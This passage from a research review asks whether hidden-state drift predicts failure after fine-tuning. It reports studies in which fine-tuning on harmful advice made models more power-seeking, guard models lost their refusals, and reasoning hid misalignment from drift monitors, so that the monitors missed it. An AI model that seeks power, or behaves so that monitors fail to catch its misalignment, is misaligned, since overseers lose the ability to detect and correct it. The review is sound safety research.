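Length can also be related to whether a model answers correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded problems that models had solved. The models then got 19.6% wrong when the length stayed about the same, 28.9% when the problem became shorter, and 34.7% when its length more than doubled. The paper used length as a proxy for the size of the edit, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. But subtracting everything associated with length could remove some of the drift related to failure.

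### New facts that disturb old ones

The third premise is that the readout uses the part of the representation that moved. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* provides some of the best evidence for this. The study defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

In the main experiment on drift, the researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some versions used place names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. The researchers then tested it on real facts it had known beforehand and measured how far its layer-14 hidden states for those subjects had moved, using cosine distance.

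| Training | Drift on known facts | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like places, ordinary fine-tuning | about 11% | 10.3 points |
| Random identifiers, ordinary fine-tuning | about 5% | 2.1 points |
| Name-like places, self-distillation | about 5% | about 3 points |

More drift was accompanied by more forgetting, as the argument predicts. But the first 5% of drift seems to have been harmless. It appeared in all three versions during the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the format of the questions. Only the drift beyond that was accompanied by substantial forgetting, so total drift would be a poor guide to how much the model forgot.

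The similarity between the new and old names, measured before training, predicted how much the model would forget. The researchers made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Across the four kinds, from random identifiers to name-like places, the average cosine similarity to real cities in the original model was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, and accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. With a million invented facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for name-like places and by no more than 4 for random identifiers.

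The study explains this with a simple model of memory. Each fact links a vector for its subject, $k$, to a vector for its answer, $u$. Learning that a new subject has answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\big(u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big)\,\big(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the two subjects.

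This explanation doesn't require the old hidden states to change. The formula holds $k_{\text{old}}$ fixed, and the damage comes from the change in the weights applied to it. Drift could then be a by-product of the same training rather than the cause of the forgetting.

The other experiments don't show whether drift causes forgetting. Penalising changes to the weights left forgetting near 10 points. Self-distillation that matched only the earlier model's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points, while matching 76 random tokens left it at about 10, so the reduction came from protecting the model's choice between plausible answers. But full self-distillation reduced both drift and forgetting, so either could have caused the other.

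A separate experiment in the same study used real facts. It trained the model on 8,000 facts the model could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Accuracy on other facts the model could recall before training fell by about 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning and about 2 points under self-distillation. The drift figures of 11% and 5% come from the experiment with invented places, so they do not explain these losses.

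### Large drift and better results

Several studies have found that the model with the most drift did best. In Wu's experiment, the single adapter caused the most drift on mathematics problems and also the largest reduction in the model's loss on their reference answers, 0.100. This result comes from one training run.

The method in *DLLM-JEPA* produced up to 3.6 times as much drift as ordinary training after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Yet it reduced forgetting of general text by 43% to 58% on the three tasks for which the study measured forgetting. Scores on a sample of MMLU barely differed between the methods.

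*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* contains an exception to its own pattern of more drift accompanying more failure. Dynamic fine-tuning, one of the rival methods, moved hidden states the furthest, but on the two Qwen models it lost the least average accuracy outside mathematics, at 0.4 and 3.5 points, compared with 0.7 and 4.6 for the rotation-preserving method. When the researchers instead counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, dynamic fine-tuning did worst of the four methods on both models. The relationship between drift and failure can therefore reverse depending on how a study scores answers.

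In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) designed a more direct test using text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can compare them. One of the models was E5, which already works well for search. Tonmoy changed it in six ways and measured how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The last two columns show the change in a standard score for the quality of the top ten search results.

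| Change to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO (points) | NFCorpus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random change to the weights | 97% | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Training on search, adapter only | 60% | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Training on search, all weights | 57% | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Larger random noise | 57% | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Training to fill in missing words, Wikipedia | 48% | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
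| Training to fill in missing words, MS MARCO | 43% | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Tonmoy describes the drift in these conditions as matched and concludes that it doesn't predict the damage. The match is loose, since the most harmful training also caused the most drift. Ranking the six changes by neighbours lost gives almost the same order as ranking them by damage, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on each benchmark. But drift didn't predict the size of the damage. Random noise and search training with all weights kept the same share of neighbours, but noise did four times as much harm on NFCorpus.

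The second model, BERT, is a clearer counterexample. It first learned by filling in missing words, so more training of that kind kept 84% of neighbours and raised its NFCorpus score by only 1.2 points. Training on search raised the score by 16.0 points, even though it kept 32% of neighbours. BERT started at 7.0%, so it had little search ability to lose. Large drift is more likely to be an improvement when a model is learning something it couldn't do before.

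Tonmoy sensibly limits the argument by accepting that drift tracks the size of the effect when the training objective stays the same. Drift may be informative for comparing ten runs of one training recipe, but it may not be for comparing a run trained on search data with one trained to predict missing words.

Compression can also cause drift without much harm. Raju found that storing weights in four bits instead of eight raised Shesha drift from 2.1% to 6.2%, with little loss of performance. Raju suggests the extra drift may be mostly rotation, which Shesha can't detect.

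The overlap between a change and the directions a behaviour depends on may predict failure better than the size of the change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measured how much of a fine-tuning update fell on the weight directions that most affect a model's safety. When all the weights were trained, this overlap distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones, including some dangerous datasets that looked harmless. The result supports the idea that direction matters, but because it concerns changes in weights, it doesn't show that the same test would work on hidden states.

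### When reasoning keeps drift out of the answer

The fourth premise is that nothing later corrects the effect of drift. Models that write out reasoning before answering have a chance to correct it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared such a model's internal drift with its answers when reasoning was on and off.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Every training set contained answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers (the dose) varied from 0% to 100%. The main test of behaviour had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources, access or influence beyond what its task required. A larger model classified the replies. Kaplan compared each fine-tuned model with one trained only on correct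 advice, so the difference reflects the harmful content rather than fine-tuning in general.

As a null test of the method, Kaplan ran every model configuration twice on the same questions, so any difference between the two runs had to be noise. Across 40 configurations, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

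Kaplan took the internal readings using Nghiem and colleagues' code, with reasoning turned off. The table gives movement along the power-seeking direction as a share of the movement at the 100% dose.

| Harmful share of training data | Internal reading | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on |
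|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 | 42% | 2% |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 | 51% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 | 54% | 7% |

With reasoning off, Qwen's drift and bad behaviour rose together, which largely fits the argument. With reasoning on, the same weights showed no detectable fall in score up to the 75% dose, although the test could usually detect a fall of about 3 points. Llama behaved like Qwen with reasoning off, and its score fell by 18.6 points at the 75% dose and 30.6 points at the 100% dose.

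Reasoning raised the share of aligned answers in every version of Qwen, and differences in that share shrink as it nears 100%. This can't fully explain why the 75% dose had less effect with reasoning on. With reasoning off, that dose cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of about 5. The same cut in odds with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned share by about 12 points, ten times the measured fall.

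A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the fall was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence reduced the fall from 22.9 points to about 15, so part of the effect may not depend on the reasoning's content. That result is less certain because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

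The model doesn't seem to have planned bad answers and then concealed them. Kaplan classified both the end of the reasoning and the answer, and less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. One possible explanation is that the training data contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help distinguish these explanations.

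The experiment does not show whether reasoning reverses the drift or only prevents it from affecting the answer. Kaplan measured the hidden states on the prompt, before any reasoning, so the states just before the final answer might have drifted much less. A monitor that reads those later states could agree better with behaviour. But an operator who later shortens or disables reasoning would still want to know about drift measured on the prompt.

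Some of the apparent protection may also come from how Kaplan handled long replies. When the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again. A test that instead cut reasoning off at 4,096 tokens showed a fall of 4.4 points at the 75% dose, so the longest reasoning may show more of the change than the rest. The results with reasoning on also came from different servers, and measurements of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between them.

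The internal readings support the second premise less well than the third. Fine-tuning on purely correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as harmful answers shifted it further, yet it did not make the model more self-interested. Most of the movement along the direction labelled "power-seeking" therefore had nothing to do with power-seeking behaviour. However, with reasoning off, training on correct advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points, a failure that the power-seeking label wouldn't lead anyone to expect.

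Repeating the training with a different random seed changed the power-seeking reading by 16% of its full range. The reading at the 25% dose was 20%, so in a single run it would be hard to distinguish from variation between seeds.

### Failure with little drift

When training changes the weights, a model can fail in new ways even if its hidden states barely move, contrary to what the argument implies. In the formula for the simple readout, the score can change through $\Delta w$ while $\Delta h$ is zero. For example, if the hidden state stays at (10, 0.1) and the readout's weights change from (0, 1) to (0, −1), the answer reverses. A drift measure taken at a middle layer would also miss any damage that occurs only in later layers.

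Clear experimental examples of failure without drift are hard to find. Luo and colleagues came close with models that soon stopped writing some of an artificial grammar's expressions but kept representing them. When those expressions appeared in a prompt, the models still predicted the next token almost as accurately as possible. But the training data had taught the models to stop writing those expressions. Luo and colleagues also compared hidden states for two inputs within the same model, so both states could have drifted together from their original positions.

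*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) disabled one layer at a time in several models. In Llama, the hidden states stayed similar while the predictions collapsed. This shows that predictions can collapse without a large change in hidden states, but removing a layer is a more drastic change than fine-tuning or an unfamiliar prompt.

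In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for harmful content, on 2,000 harmless instructions. WildGuard drifted the least of the three along safety-related directions, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%. Its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were slightly better separated than before, with a score of 1.01, up from 0.97. They suggest that fine-tuning left this distinction intact but damaged the model's use of it.

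The evidence is thin because the test had only 20 harmful prompts, of which the guard model refused seven before fine-tuning and one after. A keyword search identified the refusals, and this method may not have suited a guard model that refused so few prompts even before fine-tuning. The drift comparison also used raw distances from models with different architectures. Still, the fall in refusals conflicts with the paper's broader claim that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts predicts safety better than distance does.

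A model can also fail with little drift if it was already failing at the reference point. For this reason, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed starting models that were already misaligned. Measuring drift from an earlier, well-behaved version would help only if developers had kept that version and tested its behaviour.
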